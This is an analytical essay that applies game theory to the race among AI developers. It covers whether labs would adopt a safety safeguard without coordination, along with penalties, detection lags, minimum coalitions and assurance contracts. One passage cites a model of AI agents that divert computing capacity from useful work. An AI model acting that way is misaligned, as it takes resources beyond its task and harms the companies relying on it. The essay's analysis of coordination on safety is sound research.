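If the assumed risk is below about 12 percent, impatience and the hazard externality are enough to push labs past the assumed research share, so no contest is needed to explain the race. The calibration also fails for takeoffs shorter than about 13 months, because no value of κ then makes the assumed share a stable choice. So the claim that competition for the prize causes most of the danger is secure only for someone who already thinks the danger is very high.

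The outcome depends heavily on κ, the strength of the contest. Halving κ lowers the labs' research share from 50 to 8 percent and the risk to 49 percent. Doubling κ raises the research share to its upper limit of 95 percent and the risk to 81 percent.

One lab's restraint reduces risk much less than a rule for all labs. If a single lab adopts the common rule's research share, its two rivals reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction the rule would achieve if it applied to everyone. Milder restraint does little better in relative terms. One lab that reduces its research share to 10 percent achieves 30 percent of the reduction that a common 10 percent limit would. The restrained lab bears nearly all of the commercial loss for about a quarter of the benefit. Gan concludes that voluntary safety audits, such as those in the White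 House Accord of September 2026, do not remove the incentive to speed up.

Gan found one other way to remove both reasons to race. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would add to a danger that all of them faced equally. Labs would then slow to the coordinated pace without a rule requiring it. In practice, labs publish late and keep some research private, and publishing helps foreign rivals, so Gan treats this as a theoretical benchmark.

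### More firms and richer firms

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) found in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that when a fixed pool of industry resources is split among more firms, more of it goes into speed rather than safety, and the risk of catastrophe rises. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. In an account published by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explained that firms do this because a catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win.

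Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Whether it also makes AGI safer depends on the same critical number of firms. Below that number, extra resources make AGI safer because each firm can do more safety work alongside its capability research, while above it they make AGI more dangerous. A limit on compute could therefore increase the danger in an industry with only a few developers. Whether three or five American companies are below the critical number depends on the size of the prize and the danger, which nobody can measure well.

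Gan also found that risk rises with the number of labs, although in that model each new lab brings its own compute. With two labs, each spends 11 percent of its compute on capability research and the risk of catastrophe is 53 percent. With three, spending rises to 50 percent and risk to 75 percent. With four, spending reaches the maximum of 95 percent and risk is 81 percent. These jumps are much larger than the contest formula alone would give. The formula measures how much a developer loses from a given handicap, but the labs in Gan's model also respond to each other's speed.

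The two models differ on whether rivals follow a lab that slows down. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors found that if one firm can credibly commit to a slower and safer course, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave every firm better off. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down if the prize is large compared with what each lab keeps anyway, and by speeding up if it is small. Gan's baseline is exactly on the boundary, where they do neither. A developer that pays a modest safety cost alone should not count on its rivals to follow.

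### Estimating how decisive the race is

All these results depend on how much a lead is worth, and the evidence on that is poor. In principle, we can estimate m from market shares. If we treat shares as chances of winning, the contest formula implies that the ratio of two developers' shares equals the ratio of their capabilities raised to the power m, so we would need to observe both ratios.

Changes in market share are easier to measure than changes in relative progress. According to industry figures collected in *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026), Anthropic's share of companies' spending on language models rose from 12 percent in 2023 to 40 percent in 2025, while OpenAI's fell from 50 to 27 percent. Anthropic's share relative to OpenAI's thus grew about sixfold. Assuming better models caused all of this growth, m is about 1.3 if Anthropic gained the equivalent of a year of progress on OpenAI,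 2.6 if it gained six months, and nearly 8 if it gained only two months. There is no agreed way to measure which of these gains is right. Price, sales staff and useful products must also have played a part, and whatever they contributed lowers the estimate of m.

Data on how often customers switch providers suggest a less decisive race. In the same figures, only 11 percent of enterprise teams changed providers in a year, while 66 percent upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already used. Market shares can still shift a lot because spending is growing quickly and companies tend to add suppliers rather than replace them. A developer that falls two weeks behind would therefore keep most of its customers and might lose some new business. However, because customers tend to stay, winning them first is more valuable, which gives developers a stronger incentive to be early while the market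 is growing.

Model releases come closest to a natural experiment, since a developer's capability jumps on a known date. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) tracked daily use around three releases in early 2025 on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can access hundreds of models. Customers took up each new model quickly, and its use leveled off within weeks. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet drew users mainly from Anthropic's own previous model, and two new Gemini models from Google gained users without obvious loss to competitors. Popular apps also used several developers' models at once. These patterns are evidence against a winner-take-all market, in which each release should have pulled customers away from rivals.

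A comparison in Fradkin's data shows how hard it is to measure the capability half of the calculation. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 72.9 percent on a coding benchmark, against 60.4 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning, and its listed input price was less than half of Claude's. Yet Claude was used more. Putting these scores into the formula makes m negative, as though customers preferred weaker models. More likely, the benchmark missed qualities that customers cared about. Usage limits on Gemini's free trial version also held it back. Fradkin's data exclude companies' own apps, such as ChatGPT, and date from spring 2025, several model generations ago.

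This evidence only concerns selling models. If the real prize is being first to automate AI research, and that would give the winner a permanent lead, we can infer little about m from today's market shares. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledged that decisiveness is hard to quantify and suggested looking at how confident competitors are about how the technology will develop. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing their results. By 1942, the American and British governments were much surer that a bomb was feasible, and the United States sharply increased its spending. By analogy, m should rise as developers become more certain about which methods will work and when.

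As a working judgment, values from 1 to 5 are reasonable for a commercial race in which customers can change suppliers, and 20 is a stress test for a race to a single breakthrough. Across these values, A's 5 percent safeguard causes a competitive loss of 1 to 18 percent of the whole prize.

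## Checking whether developers would pay without an agreement

The safeguard causes A a competitive loss, but it also makes a disaster less likely, and in a disaster A would lose its chance of the prize. If that protection is worth more to A than the competitive loss, A will adopt the safeguard out of self-interest, without any coordination.

### The example with disaster risk

Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of avoiding a disaster is 80 percent if no developer pays and rises by 3.33 percentage points for each one that does, reaching 90 percent if all three pay. A disaster leaves every developer with nothing, so A's payoff is the chance of avoiding disaster times A's chance of winning times the prize, V. If A alone pays at m = 5, the chance of avoiding disaster is 83.3 percent and A's chance of winning is 27.9 percent, so its payoff is 0.232 V.

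| | m = 1 | m = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| All three pay | 0.300 V | 0.300 V |
| A alone skips | 0.299 V | 0.340 V |
| Nobody pays | 0.267 V | 0.267 V |
| A alone pays | 0.268 V | 0.232 V |

At m = 1, A does best by paying, whatever its rivals do. Paying earns it 0.300 V instead of 0.299 V if they pay, and 0.268 V instead of 0.267 V if they skip. B and C face the same choice, so all three pay without coordinating.

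At m = 5 the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by skipping whether its rivals pay (0.340 V against 0.300 V) or skip (0.267 V against 0.232 V). All three therefore skip and each gets 0.267 V, although each would get 0.300 V if all paid.

Paying stops benefiting A when m is somewhere between 1.1 and 1.2, so A would lose by paying across most of the plausible range for a commercial race, which runs from 1 to 5. Even at m = 1, with a prize of 300 units, paying gains A only 0.3 to 0.5 units. The payoffs above leave out the 1 unit it costs to run the safeguard, which is more than that gain, so A needs some further reason to pay.

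Even with a better safeguard, where each payer added 6.67 points and three payers removed the danger entirely, paying would be A's best choice only up to an m of about 2. At m = 5, A would still get more by skipping alone (0.366 V) than by paying with the others (0.333 V), because its skipping would bring back only a third of the danger.

### When two firms can hold back without a treaty

In the table, each developer chooses once. In the model by Fudenberg and Koh, two firms can react to each other by changing their speeds at any moment, within a range from zero (pausing) to one (racing). A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g, slower than racing. Whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Until a disaster happens, a firm's profit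 grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate β with its rival's.

Fudenberg and Koh compared racing with a pattern they call pacing, in which the firm that is behind races to catch up and the leader at some point waits for it. Once they are level, both advance at the speed of the threshold. If the firms start too far above the threshold, they would lose too much by waiting, so they race anyway. Whether racing or pacing lasts depends on the effective hazard, a single number that summarizes how much risk a firm takes by racing from the threshold.

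| Effective hazard | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing |
| Between the two limits | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Only pacing |

The factor 1 − g is the extra speed of racing over pacing. When both firms race, their profits grow at a rate of α − β per unit of speed, so below the first limit both firms find the extra growth worth the danger. The second limit contains α alone because it applies to a firm whose rival races regardless. If that firm slows down, it gives up the growth from its own progress, and its rival does not slow down in return.

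In one of their illustrations, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, which puts the limits at 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard of 0.9 lies between them, so either racing or pacing can last. Against a rival that always races, a firm with a small lead earns 0.345 per unit of its starting profit by racing and 0.340 by slowing down until the rival catches up, so it races. If the rival would also stop at the threshold, slowing down would be better. Both firms prefer pacing in this middle region, but neither can bring it about alone.

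Faster safety progress, higher risk and more patient firms all favor pacing. Faster safety progress helps because firms that keep to the threshold then give up less growth, but it doesn't guarantee pacing. When risk rises steadily with distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as a racing firm.

Hidden progress makes restraint harder because a firm can build a lasting lead before its rival sees it. In the middle region, pacing then remains possible only if the lag between development and deployment is short enough. Above the upper limit, pacing remains possible whatever the lag, but hidden progress makes racing possible too. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the lag.

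They model firms that care only about profit, and note that concern for the harm to society would make pacing easier. The part of the model useful for A's safeguard is how rivals react. At m = 5, A gains by skipping its safeguard only as long as B and C keep paying for theirs. If they would notice and drop their own, A would get 0.340 V briefly and 0.267 V from then on, so a patient developer would not skip.

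### Which safe conduct needs regulation

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) examines when safe development spreads among developers who copy whoever is doing well. In its basic model, two developers race over a series of rounds for a large prize. An unsafe developer moves s times as fast as a safe one and skips the cost of precautions, but has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its gains.

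When the prize is close and far larger than the income from each round, the results depend only on s and p. Two safe developers share the prize equally. Two unsafe developers also share it and reach it s times as fast, but each keeps its share only with probability 1 − p. Safety is therefore better for the pair if p is above 1 − 1/s. But an unsafe developer facing a safe one takes the whole prize unless it has a setback. Safe behavior spreads only if it earns more on average than unsafe behavior against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals, which requires p above 1 − 1/(3s).

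| Risk of a setback when s = 1.5 | Better for the developers | What spreads | Name of the zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe | Innovation |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe | Dilemma |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe | Compliance |

Han and colleagues concluded that only the dilemma zone needs regulation. Developers in the compliance zone act safely without it, and a safety rule in the innovation zone would lower developers' average payoff. That average leaves out harm to the public, so the model does not show that society is better off without rules in the innovation zone.

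Under these formulas, skipping a safeguard that takes 5 percent of a developer's speed gives an s of about 1.05 and a dilemma zone from 5 to 68 percent, which is wider than before. A safeguard that slows a developer so little is worth having at much lower levels of risk, but skipping it is nearly as tempting as skipping one that slows them a lot, because even a tiny lead wins everything in this race. A smaller slowdown reduces the pressure to skip a safeguard only if a small lead brings a small advantage.

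With more than two developers, the dilemma zone grows, and the compliance zone disappears when the prize is near, because a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe developer who wins. When the prize is distant, income from each round matters more and safe conduct usually spreads. The chance of catching unsafe developers then matters more than their speed. In part of this slower race, developers are more cautious than is good for their own payoffs, and Han and colleagues would encourage them to take more risks.

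In an experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, people did not follow the basic model's zones closely. The experiment used the same speed advantage of 1.5, with maximum risks of 10, 60 and 90 percent, one in each zone. Participants often chose unsafe development even at 90 percent, so greater danger alone may not be enough to make developers careful.

### Five factors that favor cooperation

Askell and colleagues listed five things that make a company more willing to cooperate on safety. Four of them correspond to payoffs in the running example.

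| Factor | It favors cooperation when | A's payoff at m = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | A expects its rivals to pay | (a belief, not a payoff) |
| Shared upside | The result when all pay is better | 0.300 V |
| Low exposure | Paying alone is less damaging | 0.232 V |
| Low advantage | Skipping alone brings less | 0.340 V |
| Shared downside | The result when nobody pays is worse | 0.267 V |

The factors affect one another. If A publishes evidence that it runs the safeguard, B and C have more reason to trust A, and A can expect more cooperation from them. Distrust reinforces itself in the same way. Disagreement about the danger also makes cooperation harder, because a company that thinks the risk is small sees little reason to hold back, and its more cautious rivals know this.

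At m = 5, developers face a prisoner's dilemma, so each gains by skipping even if it trusts the others to pay. For trust to be enough, the payoff from skipping alone has to fall below 0.300 V, or the payoff when all pay has to rise. Penalties are one way to lower the payoff from skipping.

### The dispute over the prisoner's dilemma

Many people who defend racing describe it as a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong essay by a philosophy teacher, quotes two of them and rejects their conclusion. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a few months' delay on AGI could leave a country permanently behind, so any arms-control deal would be extremely unstable. Hunter Ash wrote that restraint makes sense only for someone who puts the chance of doom "well north of 50%".

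In the essay's model, two sides choose whether to build superintelligence. If neither builds it, nothing changes. If one does, it either wins a prize W at the other's expense or, with probability q, loses control and causes a disaster that costs each side D. If both build, each is equally likely to finish first. Against a rival that holds back, building is worth (1 − q)W − qD, which is negative once q is above

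W/(W + D).

Above that threshold, the game is a stag hunt, in which each side holds back if it is sure the other will. Ash's threshold of 50 percent is right only if doom is as bad as winning is good. If doom is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10 percent, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the think tank RAND, models two countries that each choose between a baseline and an accelerated program. If accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 60 percent, and being first is worth 100 units more than being second, then accelerating gains that country 10 units before counting any added danger. If either country accelerates, both bear a cost c from that danger. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if c is below 10 and a coordination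 game, with the same two stable outcomes as a stag hunt, if c is above 10.

In both models, a large enough danger turns the dilemma into an assurance problem, and a side that expects its rival to race should race too. Abraham and colleagues also studied a repeated version, in which AGI may arrive in any round, and found that restraint is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and cautious development brings large benefits in the meantime. The dilemma is still a common starting point. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, by RAND's Root (2026), also begins with a one-shot version between the United States and China.

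The two camps disagree mostly about how bad a disaster would be compared with the value of winning. A commenter on the essay pointed out that winning could be worth more than its author assumed, since a leader who expects superintelligence to cure aging may believe they will die if it is delayed. Grace (2026), by contrast, argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish developer.

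The essay's second assumption matters more for A's safeguard. It assumes that the danger disappears if both sides hold back and returns in full if either side builds. Abraham and colleagues likewise assume that one accelerating country causes the full shared cost. But if A skips its safeguard, the risk of disaster rises by only 3.33 percentage points, and a 10 percent risk remains even if every developer keeps its safeguard. The essay's case for a stag hunt is reasonable for a decision to build superintelligence, but it does not apply to a decision about one safeguard.

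At m = 5, A would pay for safety regardless of what its rivals did if a disaster would make it lose about 1.2 V in addition to its chance of winning. With a prize of 300 units, that loss is about 360 units, while a developer in an even race without disasters expects to gain only 100. A company cannot lose much more than it is worth, but managers who think the disaster might kill them have more at stake. Whether A would pay therefore depends partly on whether its managers act only for shareholders or also consider their own survival.

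### Whether developers spend cheaper safety on speed

Lowering the cost of safety may not make AI safer. Drivers who feel protected by seatbelts may drive faster, and a developer with better safety methods may likewise build a more capable and more dangerous system, leaving the overall risk unchanged. This effect is called risk compensation, and *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) is a tool for exploring it. Modeling Cooperation, which helped build the tool, warns that competition can cancel the entire benefit of a safety breakthrough.

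A safety breakthrough fails to reduce risk when developers have been holding back performance for the sake of safety. The breakthrough lets them hold back less, and rivalry pushes them to trade all the added safety for performance. Risk does fall if developers are already at a performance boundary, where further capability is prohibitively expensive, because they can't make that trade. Large improvements also help, because developers reach the boundary before using up the added safety. The worrying case is a small improvement among fairly careful developers, and a modest safeguard at today's leading companies fits this description fairly well.

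A partial offset, as with seatbelts and bicycle helmets, is much more likely than a net increase in risk. Modeling Cooperation found that a net increase requires a safety method that works equally well at every level of performance and a particular formula for determining who wins the race, and it considers both conditions restrictive.

Cheaper compute has similarly mixed effects. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) shows that it can improve safety if safety gains more from extra compute than performance does. Subsidizing a developer that is only somewhat more careful than its rivals can backfire. An agreement that covers only the safeguard leaves all these choices open, so its members should monitor overall risk as well as whether everyone bears the safeguard's cost.

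### Customers, liability and recruits

So far, A's only private reason to pay for safety has been fear of disaster, but customers may give it another. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models businesses that bear costs when an AI system they use fails. They will pay more for a safer system, which gives its provider a reason to invest in safety. Competition among these businesses generally increases that investment. The paper's main model assumes a single provider, similar customers and no disruptive innovation, none of which describes frontier AI very well.

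Developers also have less incentive to pay for safety when the harm falls on someone other than the buyer. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models companies whose AI agents divert some computing capacity from useful work. A company loses income when its own agents do this, but if the diversion also harms other companies, investors in AI may not bear the full cost. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are widely spread, delayed or hard to trace. Developers may therefore recover the cost of a safeguard against embarrassing errors, but probably not the cost of one against catastrophic misuse.

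Liability is meant to close this gap by making the developer pay for harm to others. But as Askell and colleagues pointed out, a court cannot collect more than a company and its insurers can pay, so the company gives too little weight to the worst disasters. Courts may also move too slowly to affect a company that expects a decisive lead within a year or two.

Amodei's race to the top relies on reputation. In his account, a company that loses recruits to a more responsible rival copies the rival's practices. He thinks customers and the press sometimes have the same effect, and that published safety methods spread because rivals can adopt them.

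The mechanism is plausible because talented researchers are scarce and many care about safety. But Amodei doesn't count how many practices spread and how many didn't. Recruits can also reward only the safeguards they can see, which favors published policies over internal monitoring systems. Amodei concedes that the effect is strongest for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. A company that races to stay ahead so that others will copy its safeguards may add more danger than the safeguards remove.

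In the running example at m = 1, with the running cost included, private rewards worth about 0.7 units would be enough to make A pay, and a few good recruits or loyal customers might supply that. At m = 5, A gains 12 units by skipping alone and saves 1 more in running costs, so the rewards from customers, courts and recruits would have to total 13 units, or 13 percent of what A would expect to win in an even race with no risk of disaster.

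## Calculating the least coordination that works

At m = 5, A expects 0.300 V if all three developers run the safeguard and 0.340 V if A alone skips it. An agreement works if it removes this 0.040 V gain from skipping. Whether it does depends on how many developers it covers, how much a developer loses if others catch it skipping, how soon they catch it, and whether each promise depends on the others. Strength in one can make up for weakness in another, so an agreement whose members notice breaches quickly may need no fines.

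### How many developers must take part

In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1973) used a case from hockey to introduce yes-or-no choices in which each person's result depends on how many others choose the same way. After a hockey stick struck Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins and injured his brain in 1969, *Newsweek* reported why players still wouldn't wear helmets. Some were vain or feared ridicule, and many thought a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. "It's foolish not to wear a helmet. But I don't," one player said, because the others didn't. He added that if the league required helmets, everyone would wear one and nobody would mind.

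Schelling then asked how many people must cooperate for them to do better than if nobody had. He called this number k, the minimum coalition. If fewer than k people cooperate, they do worse than if nobody had. Even when at least k cooperate, those who stay out do better still. The table shows what each cooperating developer gets in the running example. For comparison, each developer gets 0.267 V when nobody cooperates.

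| m | One pays | Two pay | All three pay | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.268 V | 0.284 V | 0.300 V | 1 |
| 4 | 0.241 V | 0.269 V | 0.300 V | 2 |
| 5 | 0.232 V | 0.263 V | 0.300 V | 3 |
| 20 | 0.127 V | 0.181 V | 0.300 V | 3 |

At m = 1, even one developer gains by paying the safety cost alone, so there is no dilemma. At m = 4, a pact between two developers is worthwhile even if the third stays out. At m = 5, two developers who paid the cost would each get 0.263 V, less than the 0.267 V they get with no agreement, so the pact must include all three. The smallest worthwhile pact grows from two developers to three at an m of about 4.35.

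If the prize is 300 units, the two pact members at m = 5 fall short by only about 1 unit each. This leaves out the 1 unit it costs each member to run the safeguard, so a subsidy of slightly more than 2 units each would make the pact worthwhile. Counting the running cost also raises k to 2 at m = 1 and to 3 at m = 4. Because these margins are so small, planning for full coverage of evenly matched developers is safer unless the race is clearly not very decisive.

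In a larger industry, a pact may need only a fixed number of members, or it may work only if no more than a fixed number stay out. Schelling gave an example of each extreme. Shipowners can build a lighthouse once enough of them join to make each share of the cost affordable, however many others use the light for free. Whalers who limit their catch gain nothing if too many others keep hunting without limit. AI safeguards are closer to whaling, because every developer that stays out reduces the members' chance of winning.

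We can check this by adding equal developers to the example and splitting the same 10-point risk reduction evenly among them. At m = 5, k is 3 out of 4, 4 out of 5 and 8 out of 10. A pact can work with a few holdouts in a larger field, but it needs roughly three-quarters of the developers or more. At m = 20, even a pact of nine developers out of ten would leave its members worse off than no pact.

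### How large the penalty must be

A pact with enough members is worth having, but each member would still rather skip the safeguard while the others use it. At m = 5, A gains 0.034 V by skipping if neither rival uses the safeguard, 0.037 V if one does and 0.040 V if both do. Schelling noted that in some dilemmas the temptation to stay out grows as more people join, as it does here. A penalty large enough to deter skipping when everyone else complies is therefore large enough in the other cases too.

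To deter A, the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection must exceed the gain from cheating:

detection probability × penalty > 0.040 V.

If A has a 50 percent chance of getting caught, the penalty must be more than 0.080 V. That is 24 units of a 300-unit prize, or about 27 percent of the 90 units a complying developer expects. The running cost that A saves by cheating raises this minimum to 26 units. The next table gives the minimum penalty as a share of a complying developer's payoff, without the running cost.

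| Chance of detection | m = 5 | m = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 15% | 76% |
| 50% | 27% | 137% |
| 10% | 134% | 683% |

A penalty above 100 percent would be hard to collect because it exceeds what the developer expects to earn from the whole race. Fines alone are therefore not enough when the race is very decisive or detection is poor. Raising the chance of detection from 10 to 50 percent cuts the necessary fine by four-fifths and is probably easier to negotiate than a fine five times as large.

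False accusations weaken a penalty because a developer that might be penalized even when it complies has less reason to comply. Deterrence depends on how much cheating raises A's chance of being penalized. If inspectors catch half of all cheats but also accuse a tenth of honest developers, the penalty at m = 5 must be 0.100 V instead of 0.080 V. An honest developer then loses 0.010 V on average to false accusations, a quarter of what it could gain by cheating.

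If a disaster would leave A with nothing to pay with, a fine due at the end of the race has to be about 15 percent larger to deter it. A deposit that A pays in advance avoids this problem. Instead of being fined, A could lose a government contract or some of its customers. A profit-sharing rule would also reduce A's incentive to cheat by shrinking the prize for winning.

### How soon rivals must notice

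If the developers deal with each other for a long time, the threat that rivals will drop their own safeguards can replace a fine. To see when the threat is strong enough, we treat the payoffs as steady income rather than a one-time prize. Game theorists use T (temptation) for A's income when it alone skips safeguards, R (reward) for its income when everyone keeps them, and P (punishment) for its income when nobody does. At m = 5, T, R and P are 0.340 V, 0.300 V and 0.267 V.

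Suppose A secretly switches off its safeguard. It earns T until its rivals find out and P from then on. Let w be the share of A's future, as A values it today, that comes after the discovery. Cheating is then worth (1 − w)T + wP, and keeping the promise is worth R. Setting the second above the first and rearranging, A keeps its promise if

w > (T − R)/(T − P).

At m = 5 the right-hand side is 0.040/0.073, or 0.55, so more than 55 percent of what A cares about must come after the discovery. At m = 20, T is 0.505 V and the required share is 86 percent.

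If the future loses 5 percent of its weight each month, then w is 0.95 raised to the number of months in the detection lag. At m = 5, w stays above 0.55 for about 12 months, and at m = 20 it stays above 0.86 for about 3. This rate is far higher than any normal interest rate because it includes the chance that the race ends and rivals can no longer respond. A 5 percent chance of that each month means the race lasts 20 months on average. A 10 percent chance roughly halves the longest tolerable lags.

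| m | Share of the future that must come after discovery | Longest lag at 5% a month | Longest lag at 10% a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.21 | 30 months | 15 months |
| 5 | 0.55 | 12 months | 6 months |
| 20 | 0.86 | 3 months | 6 weeks |

These limits include the time rivals need to respond. If B and C take two months to confirm the breach, argue about it and move their chips to other work, they must discover it two months sooner. Unpredictable checks can be a little slower on average than scheduled ones and still work, because an early discovery hurts the cheat more than an equally late one helps it. If a breach is equally likely to come to light at any moment, the average lag at m = 5 can be about 16 months.

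The calculation fails if everyone knows when the race will end. Nobody can retaliate after the last day, so everyone skips the safeguard that day. Threatening on the day before to retaliate is then empty too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day. An uncertain end date avoids this, but the pact weakens as developers come to expect the finish within a few months.

A lasting lead would also shorten the tolerable lag. The formula assumes that A falls back to P as soon as its rivals respond, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model of hidden progress, retaliation cannot undo the lead a cheat has already built. This danger is small for A's safeguard. Skipping it puts A only about 13 days ahead if capability follows compute, and most of that lead disappears once B and C use their chips the same way. The danger is greater for a pact that limits the speed of research, because every month of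 undetected cheating adds to the cheat's lead.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) applies similar reasoning to countries that agree to restrain AI development. An agreement would not last if one country could secretly pull decisively ahead before the other could respond. Two equally capable countries have less time to respond than a leader and a distant follower, since even a small breakout may put one of them decisively ahead.

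### Making each promise depend on the others

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and ask what would make such a conditional promise work.

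If the others can see A leave at once, a pact that lapses when anyone leaves can hold without fines. A never gets the 0.340 V, because its rivals drop their safeguards at the same moment it does. It gets 0.300 V if it stays and 0.267 V if it leaves, so it stays. How decisive the race is doesn't affect this choice, because equal developers have equal chances at any m when all keep their safeguards or all drop them. Schelling listed this approach, to "make everybody's choice conditional on everybody else's," among the ways to escape a dilemma, alongside coercion and enforceable contracts.

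The threat to let the pact lapse must be believable. At m = 5 it is, because B and C would do slightly better with no pact than with a pact of two. At m = 4, however, B and C would each get 0.269 V by continuing without A and only 0.267 V by giving up. A can foresee that they would continue, and it would get 0.330 V outside the pact instead of 0.300 V inside. A smaller minimum coalition therefore makes a pact easier to start but also easier for one developer to stay out of. B and C could still threaten to disband, but they would have to commit in advance to something that would leave them worse off.

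A permanent lapse is also a dangerous punishment. In the running example, it lowers the chance of avoiding disaster from 90 to 80 percent, and a false alarm would have the same effect as a real breach. A temporary suspension can be enough to deter a breach. At m = 5, with the future discounted by 5 percent a month, the suspension must last about four and a half months if rivals discover the breach after three months, and about six weeks if they discover it after one. Faster detection therefore shortens the time everyone spends without the safeguard.

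None of this gets a pact started. If each developer waits to see the others accept the safety costs first, none will accept them. Fudenberg and Koh found a version of this problem in a model of two firms that can each stop developing a dangerous technology but can't start again. If news of a stop travels very slowly, racing until disaster strikes becomes self-enforcing, because a firm that stops cannot expect its rival to follow in time. With faster news, every equilibrium ends in a stop, but each firm would rather stop only after confirming that its rival has.

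Trust also matters in their model, because a firm may think its rival is the type that never stops. If trust is low, both firms race to disaster in every equilibrium. At intermediate trust, they may stop at once or never. More transparency can then make things worse before it helps, since with moderately fast detection a firm loses little by waiting for the other to stop. Once detection is fast enough, stopping first is safe again. Developers that plan to match each other's safeguards should therefore agree on a common starting date, so that none has to move first.

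Assurance contracts are designed for this. Each party signs a promise that binds it only if enough others sign by a deadline. Crowdfunding sites use the same rule when they charge backers only if a project reaches its target. Treaties often include a minimum participation clause, under which they take effect only after a stated number of countries have joined.

Suppose the safeguard pact takes effect only if all three developers sign, and m is 5. If B and C sign, A gets 0.300 V by signing and 0.267 V by refusing. If either of them refuses, A gets 0.267 V whatever it does. Signing can therefore help A but never hurt it. An organizer could make signing better in every case by promising to pay signers a small amount if the pact fails.

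If the pact needed only two signatories and B and C had signed, A would free-ride by refusing, collecting 0.340 V and leaving them with 0.263 V each. The minimum should therefore usually be higher than k. At m = 4, for example, k is 2, but with a minimum of three, all three developers sign and get 0.300 V each, provided that B and C would actually let the pact fail if A refused.

An assurance contract solves the problem of getting developers to join. But a developer that has signed can still gain by cheating in secret, so the pact also needs detection fast enough, or a penalty large enough, to keep members honest.

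### Experiments with known and uncertain thresholds

A minimum participation clause works because the whole agreement fails if one required signature is missing. Nature sometimes creates a similar threshold, such as a level of pollution that triggers a catastrophe. Two laboratory studies of climate-like games found that fear of crossing such a threshold is enough to make people cooperate only if they know where it is.

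In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) ran a game with 400 students in groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on up to 20 poker chips, ten at 10 cents each and ten at €1 each. Every chip paid 5 cents to each member of the group, whoever bought it. If the group's purchases fell below a threshold, every member lost a further sum. Before buying, the students proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding.

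In the basic version, the threshold was 150 chips and the loss was €15. In the other three versions, the students knew only that the loss was between €10 and €20, that the threshold was between 100 and 200 chips, or both. Ten groups played each version. When the students knew the threshold, 18 of 20 groups avoided the loss, and uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference. In each of the two groups that failed, one student bought far fewer chips than promised. When the threshold was uncertain, all 20 groups suffered the loss. These groups bought about 78 chips on average, compared with about 153 for groups that knew the threshold.

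When the threshold is known, an equal share is 15 chips, which cost €6. If the others buy their shares, a student who holds back even one expensive chip saves a net 95 cents, since the chip would have returned 5 cents, but loses €15. When the threshold may be anywhere in a range of 100 chips, one more chip reduces the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth 15 cents to the buyer but costs a net 95 cents, so uncertainty turns the coordination problem back into a prisoner's dilemma.

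By this reasoning, people should cooperate if the range is narrower than 15.8 chips, because a chip is worth buying only if €15 divided by the width of the range exceeds 95 cents. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this prediction with 500 students and five ranges, all centered on 150.

| Threshold | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who bought at least what they pledged |
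|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Cooperation broke down between a range of 10 chips and a range of 20, as predicted. In the 145 to 155 version, the six groups without certain success still had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding the loss. The first and last rows match the 2012 experiment in both design and results, so the two studies may share some data. Groups cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when there is no threshold, according to a later review in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*.

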